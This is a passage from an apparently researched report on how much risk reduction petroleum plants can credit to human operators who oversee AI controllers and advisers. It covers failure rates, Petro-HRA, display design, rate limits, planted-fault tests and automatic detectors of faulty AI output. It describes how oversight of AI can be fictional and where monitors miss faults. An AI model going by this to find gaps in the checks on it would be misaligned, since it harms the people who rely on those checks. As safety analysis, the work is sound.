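Observing the process can catch some errors that the comparison misses. In the example with the faulty flow meter, the level sensor shows the rise even though both tools recommended the same setting. The operator has 28 minutes to notice the rise and start correcting it.

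Operators' checks work best when the AI only gives advice and the control function has its own sensors, which can show the operator what the advice has done to the process. But Markussen and colleagues see the boundary between the systems that run a plant and those that analyse its data becoming less clear. If a company replaces the sensor readings on the control-room screens with the AI's estimates, the operator loses this independent check, even though the AI still only advises.

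An operator who notices the problem also needs a way to act that doesn't depend on the faulty system. If the AI and the manual override run on the same computer and it freezes, pressing the override button won't move the valve, so Markussen and colleagues never count such an override as an independent barrier. The override would still work if the AI had only miscalculated, but a company has to decide in advance what it can rely on, and it can't know which fault will occur. A hand-operated valve would work whether the AI miscalculated or the computer froze.

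A company can find shared parts by tracing each reading the operator relies on from the screen back through the software, network and power supply to the sensor, and checking at each step whether the AI depends on the same part. Engineers use a similar method, called failure modes and effects analysis, to work out what would happen if each component failed. The NTSB concluded that this analysis would probably have revealed the weaknesses in the Royal Majesty's navigation system.

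The NTSB also recommended that such systems compare several independent position receivers and warn the crew if they differ significantly. Independence is essential because the Royal Majesty already had an alarm that compared two positions, but those positions were not independent.

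## How much risk reduction can be credited to an operator who has to notice the fault?

Safety standards usually let a company claim at most a tenfold reduction in accident frequency for a barrier that depends on a person. That figure assumes the operator gets an alarm, has enough time to respond and knows what to do. For an AI fault that sets off no alarm, the evidence supports a lower figure, and for some faults no credit.

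### Counting barriers

Analysts start with how often a dangerous fault occurs and divide by the risk reduction factor (RRF) of each independent barrier:

accident frequency = fault frequency / (RRF₁ × RRF₂ × …)

The risk reduction factor is 1 divided by the probability that a barrier fails when it is needed. An automatic shutdown that fails one time in 100 has a factor of 100, and an operator who misses one fault in 10 has a factor of 10. Engineers call this kind of calculation a layer of protection analysis. IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industry, has an annex on it (IEC, 2016).

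The fault frequency is hard to estimate for software, so the standards limit how low a company may set it. Markussen and colleagues explain that if a supplier has not developed a control function to a certified integrity level (a reliability grade with strict development rules), the analyst must assume that dangerous undetected faults occur more than once every 10 years. IEC 61511 sets nearly the same limit, one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours (about 11 years).

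Suppose the AI controller on the vessel has no certified level. The company can claim at best one dangerous fault in 10 years. If it also claims a factor of 10 for the operator, it gets one accident in 100 years. Companies set their own targets, because Havtil requires acceptance criteria but doesn't define the limits. If this company's target is one accident in 10,000 years, it needs a further factor of at least 100 from elsewhere, such as an automatic shutdown with its own sensor. The less the operator catches, the more the other barriers have to do:

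| Faults the operator fails to stop | Risk reduction factor | Accident frequency, at best | Factor needed from other barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | Once in 100 years | 100 |
| 20% | 5 | Once in 50 years | 200 |
| 50% | 2 | Once in 20 years | 500 |
| 80% | 1.25 | Once in 12.5 years | 800 |
| All | 1 | Once in 10 years | 1,000 |

Once in 10 years is the most favourable rate the company may assume, and the AI may do much worse. If an AI adviser makes 10,000 recommendations a year and one in 1,000 is dangerous, operators face 10 dangerous ones a year. If they reject nine, one still gets through every year.

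### The conditions attached to the factor of 10

IEC 61511 allows a company to claim a risk reduction factor of up to 10 for an operator's response to an alarm without designing the alarm as a certified safety system. To do so, the company needs a written description of the response, evidence that the operator has enough time for it, and assurance that the operator will be trained to carry it out. The alarm can't share a sensor with the automatic safety function, or with the control system if losing control would create the danger.

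A company that wants to claim a risk reduction factor of more than 10 has to design the whole chain to the standard, including the sensor, the alarm display, the operator's response and the equipment that stops the process.

Even with an alarm, an operator can't automatically be credited with reducing risk by a factor of 10. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* considers how nuisance alarms and floods of simultaneous alarms affect the dependability of operators in process plants. An operator who has silenced the same false alarm 20 times this week may also silence a real one.

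Markussen and colleagues apply the limit of 10 to any barrier that a person has to activate. They describe it as a maximum, so a company still has to show that its own operators justify that much credit. This is difficult when an AI fault triggers no alarm, because the company has no signal to tie a written response to, and nobody knows when the operator will start to respond.

### Why a silent fault rarely justifies 10

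To be credited with a risk reduction factor of 10, operators have to notice the fault, understand it, choose the right action and carry it out in nine cases out of 10. If these four steps are independent and equally difficult, operators have to get each one right more than 97% of the time. An operator who notices only half of the faults can't be credited with a factor above 2, however well they handle the ones they notice.

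The AutoCAMS results give a rough idea of the risk reduction factor for a fault without an alarm. Among warned students, 80% missed the first silent fault, which corresponds to a factor of 1.25. Among those who had seen failures in training, 18% missed it, which corresponds to a factor of about 5.5. A company that claims a factor of 10 is claiming a better result than either group achieved.

People were better at rejecting wrong advice in some conditions. After a diagnostic aid had failed early on, only 2 of 44 students followed its final wrong diagnosis, which corresponds to a risk reduction factor of 22. A factor of 10 may therefore be achievable for an operator who reviews an AI adviser's recommendations one by one, although an error rate based on two errors is very uncertain.

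A small safety margin can rule out a risk reduction factor of 10 even if the operator is attentive. In the earlier example of a slow drift on the vessel, 22% of responses came too late when the margin was 4 points. That limits the factor to about 4.5, even if no operator overlooks or misjudges the drift. With a margin of 3.5 points, the limit is 1.25.

Risk reduction is also limited when the operator relies on the same readings as the AI. If 10% of the AI's dangerous faults come from a sensor or network that also supplies the operator's only readings, the operator can't see those faults. An operator who caught every other fault would reduce risk by a factor of 10, and one who missed 10% of the others would reduce it by a factor of about 5. If 20% of the faults came from shared readings, an operator who caught all the others would reduce risk by a factor of only 5.

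Companies can easily overstate the risk reduction from operators when they combine different kinds of faults. Suppose half of the AI's dangerous faults set off an alarm and operators miss 5% of them, while the other half are silent and operators miss 80%. The risk reduction factors are 20 and 1.25, and their average is above 10. But operators miss 42.5% of all the faults, so the real factor is about 2.4. The analyst has to average the probabilities of failure, not the factors, because the silent faults cause nearly all the accidents.

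Adding a second person reduces risk less than multiplying the two people's miss rates would suggest. If the operator misses 10% of faults and a shift leader independently misses 10%, together they would miss 1%, a risk reduction factor of 100. But a shift leader who looks at the same screen and hears the operator's explanation may miss half of the faults that the operator missed. Together they would then miss 5%, a factor of 20. The NRC's guidance on SPAR-H, a method for estimating human error in nuclear plants, has a separate step for this kind of dependence.

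### Adjusting the estimate with Petro-HRA

A company can estimate how likely people are to fail instead of choosing a round number. Petro-HRA is a method for doing this in petroleum accident scenarios. Norwegian research organisations, DNV, Statoil (now Equinor) and Idaho National Laboratory adapted it from SPAR-H. According to IFE's *The Petro-HRA Project*, the method appeared in 2017, several Norwegian petroleum projects have used it since, and Equinor later paid for an update.

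The analyst defines the scenario, interviews and observes operators, breaks the task into steps and identifies what could go wrong at each. After that, the analyst calculates the probability of failure by multiplying a standard starting value by a number for each condition that makes failure more or less likely. Finally, the analyst looks for ways to reduce the errors.

*Petro-HRA* (Bye, Laumann and colleagues, 2016) lists nine such conditions: time, threat stress, task complexity, experience and training, procedures, the human-machine interface, the organisation, teamwork, and the physical working environment. A moderate shortage of time multiplies the probability of failure by 10 and a severe one by 50. At the worst level for time, the analyst treats failure as certain. High threat stress, such as fear for one's life, multiplies the probability of failure by 25. An interface that does not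 show some of the information needed for a reliable decision multiplies it by 50.

If the starting probability for the vessel is 1%, a value chosen here for illustration, the method gives these results:

| Situation | Multiplier | Probability of failure | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear alarm and enough time | 1 | 1% | 100, of which the standards allow 10 |
| Clear alarm, moderate shortage of time | 10 | 10% | 10 |
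| No alarm, and the screen lacks necessary information | 50 | 50% | 2 |
| No alarm, information lacking, moderate shortage of time | 500 | Certain | 1 |

In the last row, the multiplication gives 500%, so the analyst treats failure as certain. Bye and colleagues list a failure probability above 0.1 as one criterion for assessing an error more closely. That probability means a risk reduction factor below 10, so an analyst who follows these criteria would look again at exactly the cases where a company can't justify the usual credit.

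The method fits silent faults less well than it fits alarms. IFE describes it as a method for what people do after an initiating event, and like the NRC's method, it counts time from a cue. If the analyst takes the level reaching 56% as the cue, the operator may have plenty of time. If the operator is unlikely to react before the level reaches 80%, no time is left and failure is certain. The choice of cue therefore affects the result as much as any multiplier.

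The multipliers are also less exact than they look. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) traces the original values partly to expert judgement, and Petro-HRA's developers chose theirs after comparing research and other methods. *QHRA Guidance* lists the lack of data on error probabilities as a practical problem with this kind of analysis. An analyst who calls the shortage of time on the vessel moderate would get a risk reduction factor of 10, while one who calls it severe would get 2.

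Petro-HRA is still useful because it requires analysts to write down why the operator should succeed. Bye and colleagues warn that people in interviews may insist that an error "would never happen here", so they advise analysts to ask what could prevent someone from completing the task, or what might happen if a less experienced operator were on duty. A company that claims a risk reduction factor of 10 without asking such questions is assuming that its operators can do the job.

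### The case for giving people more credit

In this arithmetic, a barrier gets credit only against faults that the analyst has listed, but operators can also respond to faults that nobody listed. On the Lion Air aircraft's flight before the one that crashed, the crew stopped the unwanted tail movement although Boeing had given them no warning that named its cause. An automatic shutdown, by contrast, acts only on the quantities its designers chose to measure. Markussen and colleagues consider AI systems not yet suited to handling new and complex situations alone, so they expect human oversight to remain essential for the foreseeable future.

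*Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2017), a conference paper from a process safety consultancy, argues that a person's response to an alarm, a troublesome reading or a sample result can be a great safeguard, because people can diagnose false alarms and prevent needless shutdowns. Avoiding a shutdown can improve safety because it also avoids a restart, which can be dangerous. The Texas City explosion, for example, happened during a restart.

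But operators who can dismiss false alarms can also dismiss real ones by mistake. At Texas City and on the Deepwater Horizon, experienced people found harmless explanations for readings that showed danger. A company that wants operators to prevent needless shutdowns has to count the real alarms they dismiss as well as the needless shutdowns they fail to prevent.

Skilled operators' ability to improvise is a good reason to keep them in the control room, but it does little to justify a higher risk reduction factor. Nobody can say in advance what share of unforeseen faults a crew will handle successfully. Known successes are also a biased sample, because people remember them and may never learn about a fault that another crew overlooked without consequences. The company can use the low factor to work out how much protection it has to provide by other means, and treat the crew's ability to handle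 unforeseen faults as an extra benefit.

### What Havtil has found in companies

Some companies rely on the operator without choosing a risk reduction factor. Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), who work at Havtil, report that many experts and leaders call their systems safe because people will always be in the loop to detect problems and intervene. Some developers and leaders they met seemed unaware of the research on how well people can do this.

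They also found that companies had not sufficiently assessed whether the systems give people the information they need, whether people might trust the systems too much or too little, and how much work people would have. This was a particular problem where companies expected people to monitor the system and intervene. Human factors specialists had only a limited role in the projects. Safety delegates, who represent workers on safety matters, often had none, even when a project significantly changed the work.

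Some developers argue that involving users covers these risks. Lootz and colleagues met user representatives in projects, but some had joined late or concentrated on normal operation. An operator who helps design a convenient screen for the vessel's daily running may never have to consider how that screen would look while the AI was slowly overfilling the vessel.

In Havtil's *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry*, Lootz says that companies often assess each AI system separately, without considering how they will work together. This can lead companies to credit operators with too much risk reduction. If five project teams each count the same control-room operator as a barrier, each team may assume that the operator has time to watch its system closely.

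No AI incidents had been reported to Havtil by the time of that interview, so these assumptions can't yet be corrected from experience. A lack of accidents is also weak evidence that the operator catches faults. If the vessel's AI caused a dangerous fault once every 10 years on average and the operator missed every one, the plant would still have about a 61% chance of going five years without an accident.

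These observations come from audits since 2018 and from meetings with companies that supply or use AI. Lootz and colleagues give no counts, and Havtil, the regulator, chooses its audits according to risk, so their account doesn't show how common the problem is across the industry. They also met AI developers who knew the petroleum industry and its major accident risks well and were highly motivated to qualify their systems properly. Still, Havtil reports as a general finding that many companies rely on a constant human presence.

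### Testing whether oversight is real

*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a person officially supervises an AI system but can't exercise independent judgement. The paper calls for organisations to test whether reviewers have the necessary expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection from their employer. Its proposals include a minimum time for reviewing safety-critical decisions, access to the original evidence, a clear way to override the system, and failure limits at which the organisation must stop using the system.

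An operator's authority to act can matter as much as skill. Suppose the vessel's level is rising by 3 points a minute, so the operator has 8 minutes to act but needs a manager's permission to stop the inflow. If getting permission takes 4 minutes, only 4 remain for everything else. With the response times assumed earlier, the share of late responses rises from 22% to about 64%, and the best possible risk reduction factor falls from about 4.5 to 1.6. Letting the operator stop the inflow without permission would remove that delay, whereas more training in how the vessel behaves would not.

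*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. In its framework, catching errors depends on whether they are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work. A company that tests only its operators' skill could therefore overlook a fault that leaves no sign on the screen. The paper also warns that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to do so.

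Some of this is entering control-room practice. The 2025 update of CRIOP, a Norwegian method for reviewing the design of control centres, added material on meaningful human control and the use of AI. SINTEF's *CRIOP* (2025) reports that the new version has already been used for Neptun Deep, a remotely operated platform, and for an autonomous ferry in Stockholm.

Kasneci and Kasneci also suggest measuring how long reviews take, how often reviewers override the AI and how many deliberately planted errors they detect. Override rates are hard to interpret on their own. If operators accept 99% of an AI adviser's valve settings, the adviser may be very good or the operators may not be checking. The company can tell whether they are checking by planting wrong settings and counting how many they catch. Software can block the planted settings before they reach the valve, and the company can use a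 simulator to test how operators supervise an AI controller.

The lower the miss rate a company claims, the more tests it needs. Operators who miss 10% of faults would still have about a 35% chance of catching 10 planted faults in a row. To show with 95% confidence that operators miss no more than 10%, a company needs 29 independent tests without a miss, or 46 with one miss. The planted faults also have to resemble the ones for which the company wants credit. Tests that use only sudden jumps in the vessel's level would not show whether operators can detect a slow drift or a false reading.

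Neither of the 2026 papers shows that such tests reduce accidents. Kasneci and Kasneci present theirs as a perspective without new data, and Gaube and colleagues offer a framework that grew out of a research seminar. Tests can also overstate how well operators detect faults, because operators may watch more closely when they know that planted faults are coming. But a company that has run the tests at least has a measured detection rate for the calculation. If that rate is 60%, the risk reduction factor is 2.5.

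## What improves detection, and when should it be automated?

A company whose operators catch only 60% of planted faults can help them catch more, or it can have equipment detect the faults. Better displays make faults easier for operators to see, and limits on the AI give them more time to respond, though both have drawbacks. Automatic detection is usually the better choice when a few measurements define the danger and stopping the process is safe. Where nobody can say in advance what to measure, or where a shutdown is dangerous, people will still have to notice some faults.

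### Displays that show change

An operator can't tell from a screen showing only "53%" whether the level in the vessel is steady or rising. A graph of past readings shows this if it covers enough time. Suppose the level drifts upwards by 0.1 percentage points a minute and the software fits a straight line through the readings. With 10 one-minute readings, the slope of the line is typically off by about 0.11 points a minute, so noise can hide the drift completely. With 30 readings, the typical error is about 0.02 points a minute, a fifth of the drift.

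The scale matters too. On a graph 20 centimetres high, a rise of 3 percentage points is 6 millimetres if the scale runs from 0 to 100%, and 3 centimetres if it runs from 40% to 60%.

In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) measured how much such graphs help people supervise drones. Five experienced military operators each watched five simulated drones, checking 13 values for each drone against a paper checklist. They could see only one drone's values at a time. Checking one drone took 5 minutes, and finding the source of a fault took 13 minutes on average.

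The researchers then improved the display in steps. When it marked each value as normal, warning or fault and showed all the drones at once, operators detected most faults early, after 5 seconds on average, but found the source no faster. Adding graphs of each value over time helped them find the source, which they did in under 5 minutes in 95% of cases.

The same five operators used every version, at least a month apart, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Operators could supervise only about 10 drones with the graphs, compared with 15 to 17 before, because they spent more time tracing faults. Porat and colleagues consider the graphs suitable only for mature systems that have few faults and a well-established link between each value and its source. A newly installed AI controller is unlikely to meet those conditions.

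Operators in the study also had to click on a value to open its graph, which they have little reason to do if every value is marked as normal. To help operators detect silent faults, the most important graphs should always be on the screen.

Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed another approach, ecological interface design, which displays the physical relations between the readings. For the vessel, a screen could show the inflow and outflow as two bars joined by a line that tilts when the flows differ. If the line tilts but the level reading stays the same, the operator can see the contradiction without subtracting one flow from the other, which nobody did at Texas City.

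Vicente and colleagues tested this kind of display on DURESS, a simulation of two heated water reservoirs. People who could see the mass and energy balances generally diagnosed faults better than people who saw only the state of the equipment. The display made less difference in normal operation. Such a display needs working flow meters, and it can't reveal a mismatch smaller than the meters' error.

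Poor display design can also create hazards. In the Politecnico di Torino experiments with a simulated formaldehyde plant, described earlier, the button that closed a window and the button for an emergency shutdown were both blue, and one participant pressed the wrong one (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*). For decisions under time pressure, Markussen and colleagues recommend showing a few essential values, visual or audible cues, and short descriptions of suggested actions.

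### A second pair of eyes

Some operators miss faults because they have too much else to do, and a colleague can take over part of the work. In another of Porat and colleagues' experiments, two people shared control of a slow ground vehicle, one driving and the other looking for hazards. They missed 3% of obstacles, compared with 6% when one person did both jobs. The comparison involved only nine people.

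Coordination, however, takes time. Teams of three who watched a building through three drones missed 1% of the vehicles leaving it, while single operators with extra software tools missed 3%. But the teams took 13 minutes to get the operation running steadily, compared with 3.5 minutes for the single operators. On the vessel, a second person would help most with slow faults, where the crew has a few minutes to decide who checks what.

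### Limits that leave more time

A company can also restrict how quickly the AI may change a setting. Suppose a software error makes the vessel's AI controller try to close the outlet valve completely. The valve is normally 60% open and passes 500 litres a minute. If it closes by r percentage points a minute, the level after t minutes has risen by about:

rise in level (in points) = 0.042 × r × t²

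The formula holds until the valve is fully closed. After that, the level rises by 5 points a minute. The table uses the response times assumed earlier for the vessel, with a median of 5 minutes.

| Fastest change allowed in the valve opening | Time until 80% | Time available | Responses that come too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 6 minutes | 4 minutes | 64% |
| 10 points a minute | 9 minutes | 7 minutes | 29% |
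| 5 points a minute | 12 minutes | 10 minutes | 12% |
| 2 points a minute | 19 minutes | 17 minutes | 2% |

The drawback is a slower response to real disturbances. If the inflow suddenly rises by 200 litres a minute, the valve has to open by another 24 points. At 2 points a minute, this takes 12 minutes, and the level rises by 12 points in that time. At 5 points a minute, the level rises by about 5 points.

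The limit has to be outside the AI's software, because an error there could disable it. The limit also shouldn't apply to the operator's commands or to a shutdown.

A limit on speed doesn't stop the AI from moving the valve slowly to a bad setting. The company could add a second limit that keeps the valve within 5 points of the opening given by a conventional calculation. At worst, the vessel would retain about 42 litres a minute too much, and the level would take 72 minutes to reach 80%. This protection fails if the flow meter used in the calculation is wrong, and it prevents the AI from making useful adjustments more than 5 points from the calculated opening.

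AI that only gives advice can also update it too quickly for the operator to keep up. Porat and colleagues describe an experiment by Cummings and colleagues in which one person supervised a network of unmanned vehicles while software proposed new plans at different rates. Rapid replanning could overload the operator and make the whole system perform worse. Operators may therefore check an AI's recommended valve setting less carefully if it changes every minute than if it changes every hour.

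Wider safety margins also give operators more time to detect faults, mainly slow ones, but the plant loses some of the profit it would make by running closer to its limits.

Keeping people away from a hazard protects them even when operators detect it late or not at all. Markussen and colleagues say such restrictions are often the easiest way to reduce the risk of harm to people. At Texas City, the people who died were in or near temporary office trailers close to the unit. The operators' mistake would probably have killed far fewer people if the trailers had been farther away. But restricting access doesn't prevent spills or equipment damage, and someone may still have to enter the area for maintenance.

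### Support for diagnosis

An operator who has noticed a problem still has to work out what to do. In the Torino study, four groups of participants received different kinds of help. The first group had paper procedures and a plain list of alarms. The second had the same procedures, with colours showing which alarms were most urgent. The third had procedures on the screen, and the fourth also had AI advice.

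Even the simplest improvement, colouring the alarms, helped. Without colours, people reacted more slowly, opened more screens than they needed and sometimes followed the procedure for the wrong alarm. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) found that people with coloured alarms and paper procedures rated their procedures as slightly more helpful than any other group did, including the group with AI.

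*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared people who had AI support with people who did not. The AI used a probabilistic model, built from expert knowledge and the plant's physical equations, to check for deviations and select a procedure. A second model, trained by trial and error, suggested exact control settings. The paper gives a total of 47 participants, although its two groups add up to 48.

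People with the AI reacted sooner, brought the plant back to normal faster, followed the correct settings more closely and rated the work as less demanding. Yet the final consequences for the plant, such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same with and without the AI. In the hardest scenario, when many alarms sounded at once, people with the AI became less accurate and found the work more demanding. This is disappointing because information overload is one of the main reasons for building such support.

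The AI group also scored lower on situational awareness, according to the paper's results and discussion, although the abstract reports an increase. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, report the same trade-off and warn that awareness may fall as operators become too dependent on the system's guidance.

Many participants didn't use the AI as its designers intended. According to *Lessons Learnt*, many preferred the written procedures, and some used the AI only when short of time. Apparent conflicts between the two sometimes confused participants who tried to follow both, and they then stopped using the AI. Others didn't notice its suggestion straight away or skipped essential steps. A company that adds AI advice to existing procedures should therefore make sure the two agree, or tell operators which to follow when they don't.

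The Torino experiments did not test what happens when the support is wrong, because the researchers treated its suggested settings as ideal. Research in other fields suggests this is a serious gap. In an experiment summarised by ICREA (2025), people compared faces with the help of an AI. When the researchers simulated a malfunction by reversing the AI's answers, the faulty AI could harm performance more than a good AI improved it, especially when the task was difficult, as diagnosing an unfamiliar fault in a plant is.

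*How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State News, 2025) describes research that reached a similar conclusion. The researchers recommend that organisations test people and algorithms together, with good, mediocre and poor AI performance. For the vessel, such a test would include a case where the support wrongly attributes the problem to a brief surge in the inflow when the AI controller has closed the valve too far. The support also needs measurements separate from the controller's, because a false reading used by both could cause both to make errors.

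### How automatic detectors work and what they miss

Equipment can detect a fault by comparing a measurement with a fixed limit, the process with a physical model, or the AI's inputs with its training data.

A safety function, with its own sensor and a fixed limit, might stop the vessel's inflow at a level of 75%. It can itself fail unnoticed between tests. If the equipment develops a hidden fault at a low, steady rate, the average probability that it fails when needed is approximately:

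probability of failure = failure rate × time between tests / 2

With one hidden failure in 50 years and a test every year, this gives 1%, or a risk reduction factor of 100. Testing only every two years lowers the factor to 50. Markussen and colleagues warn that companies may use data from advisory systems to justify longer intervals between tests, which would leave dangerous faults undetected for longer.

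A monitor based on a physical model calculates what the readings should be and compares them with the actual readings. On the vessel, it could do the mass balance automatically. If each flow meter can be off by 5 litres a minute, the monitor has to tolerate a mismatch of up to 10 litres a minute, or 6 points of level an hour, to avoid false alarms.

However, a mass balance would miss the most direct AI error. If the controller closes the valve too far, the outflow falls and the level rises exactly as the model predicts, so there is no mismatch. To catch this error, the monitor has to use the model to look ahead:

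level in 10 minutes = current level + 10 × (inflow − outflow) / 100

If the inflow is 500 litres a minute and the AI suddenly cuts the outflow to 200, the formula predicts a level of 80% while the actual level is still 50%. An alarm at that moment gives the operator 8 minutes to respond, compared with about 80 seconds for an ordinary alarm at 70%.

Physical models can be slow or raise false alarms when the process is complicated, as one did in the Louisiana test well.

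The third kind of monitor learns what the data normally look like and flags unusual data. *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta, 2026) describes how to build one. Engineers fit a model to records of normal operation, then use statistics and expert knowledge to set a threshold for how far new data can deviate before the monitor raises an alert.

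The paper's example is an automatic insulin pump whose user has eaten without entering the meal. The pump then delivers too little insulin, and a fault in its controller could have the same effect. The researchers turn the glucose and insulin readings into images and train software to recognise those that follow such a meal. The data include 1,555 of these images, but they come from only 55 snacks eaten by five patients, so they provide much less evidence than 1,555 independent images would. The experiment is also a weak test of the paper's stated aim of catching deviations that nobody foresaw, because the software is trained on examples of the problem it is meant to find.

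On the vessel, such a monitor could flag an inflow higher than any in the AI's training data. It would also need to check combinations of inputs, because a high inflow and a nearly closed valve may each be normal alone but dangerous together. It would miss foam that didn't change any of the AI's inputs, and software errors that occur with ordinary inputs.

| Detector | What it compares on the vessel | A fault it can catch | A fault it misses |
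|---|---|---|---|
| Safety function | A second level sensor with a fixed limit | The AI overfills the vessel | The AI postpones the replacement of a worn part |
| Physical model without prediction | The change in level with the flows | A large leak or a false reading | The AI closes the valve too far |
| Monitor of unusual inputs | The AI's inputs with its training data | An inflow outside the AI's experience | A software error with normal inputs |

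False alarms are a particular problem for the third kind, because unusual conditions are often harmless. A monitor that checks the inputs once a minute and wrongly flags 1% of normal minutes would raise about seven false alarms in a 12-hour shift and more than 5,000 a year. If it caught 10 dangerous situations a year, only about one alarm in 500 would be real. The false-alarm rate can be much higher than 1%. In the Tennessee Eastman simulation, a 2026 neural network flagged 13% of normal readings.

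Software can also monitor the operator. Abbas and colleagues trained a model on the plant's readings, its alarms and the participants' actions, and report that it predicted who would fail in the hardest scenario with 95.8% accuracy. They identified which of the model's internal states meant failure by comparing them with the known results, so the model still needs to be tested on new people. Amazu and colleagues searched plant logs for signs that an operator would respond badly to an alarm.

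Even an accurate model of this kind would raise many false alarms if failures were rare. Suppose operators fail in 5% of incidents and the model is wrong 4.2% of the time, whether they fail or succeed. In 1,000 incidents, it would predict 48 of the 50 failures but also raise 40 false alarms.

### DNV's case for automating more barriers

Markussen and colleagues recommend that the industry explore automatic detection of unsafe conditions caused by AI, and further automation of independent barriers. They argue that growing automation makes it harder for operators to know when to activate a barrier, and that AI will probably make this worse. A barrier that works without a person avoids this problem and isn't subject to the limit of 10 on the risk reduction factor. They don't estimate how well automatic detectors would perform or how many false alarms they would raise, so their recommendation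 doesn't establish that suitable detectors exist.

For the vessel, an operator who reduces the accident rate by a factor of 10 brings it to one in 100 years. Adding an independent shutdown that reduces it by a further factor of 100 would bring it to one in 10,000 years.

Even automating only the detection helps. If an independent sensor sounds an alarm for the fault early enough, the company can write a procedure for the alarm and train its operators to respond. It then has a much better case for claiming the factor of 10.

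### Unnecessary shutdowns

A shutdown triggered by a false reading costs money, and restarting the process can be dangerous. Suppose each restart of the vessel has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident. One unnecessary shutdown every 10 years would then add one accident every 10,000 years, doubling the rate that remains with the automatic shutdown in place. One unnecessary shutdown a year would bring the total to about one accident every 900 years, which is still better than relying on the operator alone but far from the target of one every 10,000 years.

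Engineers can reduce unnecessary shutdowns by using several sensors. In the table, the sensors fail independently. Each one misses 1% of dangerous conditions and, once every 10 years, gives a false reading high enough to cause a shutdown.

| What triggers the shutdown | Dangerous conditions missed | Unnecessary shutdowns |
|---|---|---|
| The only sensor | 1% | One in 10 years |
| Either of two sensors | 0.01% | One in 5 years |
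| Both of two sensors | 2% | Very rare if technicians repair faults quickly |
| Any two of three sensors | 0.03% | Very rare if technicians repair faults quickly |

Three sensors improve both figures, but they cost more and need more maintenance. If 10% of sensor failures have a shared cause, the three-sensor arrangement misses about 0.1% of dangerous conditions instead of 0.03%.

The AI can also cause unnecessary shutdowns by running the process too close to the limit. Markussen and colleagues therefore want companies to train it to stay away from the limits that trigger the safety function. A controller that was rewarded more for keeping the vessel at 74% would repeatedly trigger a shutdown set at 75%.

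### Processes that can't simply stop

A floating rig would drift without its thrusters, so the automatic response has to be to switch to another controller. That controller needs its own sensors and must be able to take over from whatever state the AI has left the rig in. Where the operator has to take over by hand, Markussen and colleagues want companies to check that this is possible under all operating conditions, which for a rig would include a storm.

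The system can also share the decision with a person. Porat and colleagues cite an experiment by Ruff and colleagues on remotely operated vehicles, in which people did best when the automation acted only with their consent. They did worse when it acted unless they objected, or when they had no automation. But waiting for consent takes time. If the vessel's level rises by 3 points a minute and an alarm sounds at once, 22% of operators would consent too late.

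A compromise is to give the operator 5 minutes to decide and then stop the inflow automatically. With the assumed response times, half of the operators would have responded by then, and the system would act for the rest with 3 minutes to spare. An operator could still cancel a necessary shutdown, so the company might also want a fixed limit that nobody can override.

### Faults nobody specified, and operators with even less to do

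Automatic barriers can miss faults that their designers didn't foresee, so operators should keep the authority to stop the process even where shutdown is automatic.

But more automation makes operators worse at noticing such faults. Markussen and colleagues point out that designers tend to automate what they can and leave people with an arbitrary set of tasks and little support. The more reliable the system is, the less likely the operator is to take over in a critical situation. An operator who knows that a shutdown will stop the vessel at 75% has less reason to worry at 60%. Practice with the process and with simulated failures can counteract this, but the company has to pay for that training on top of the automation.

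These objections weigh more heavily on some uses of AI than on others:

| Situation | Reasonable arrangement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The vessel can overfill within minutes | Automatic shutdown with its own sensors | Many operators would respond too late |
| The level drifts over several hours | Automatic alarm, with a shutdown as backup | The operator has time to find the cause and avoid a shutdown |
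| AI helps hold a floating rig in position | Automatic alarm and a tested backup controller | Switching everything off is dangerous |
| AI sets maintenance intervals | Engineers review each change before it takes effect | The process may give no sign until a part breaks |

### Official guidance

Official guidance supports keeping people involved without relying on them alone. The 2025 guidance on AI in industrial control from CISA and its partner agencies calls for human oversight and failsafe mechanisms. According to Markussen and colleagues, Havtil's rules require a system to enter or maintain a safe state if part of it fails, and require companies to know the condition of their barriers.

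Companies decide for themselves how to meet these requirements for AI. Markussen and colleagues reported in 2024 that the petroleum industry had no standard or guideline specifically for using AI safely, so each company had to justify its own approach. They recommend joint guidelines, which would also help smaller companies that lack specialists. A technical report from the international standards bodies, ISO/IEC TR 5469, already covers AI in safety functions, but the petroleum industry more often uses AI for advice and control.

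SINTEF's CRIOP method can help improve the control room itself. It combines checklists with discussions in which operators and designers work through possible incidents step by step. They could, for example, discuss an AI controller that slowly overfills the vessel without setting off an alarm. At each step, they would ask which reading had changed, whether it was on the screen, and who had time to look at it.
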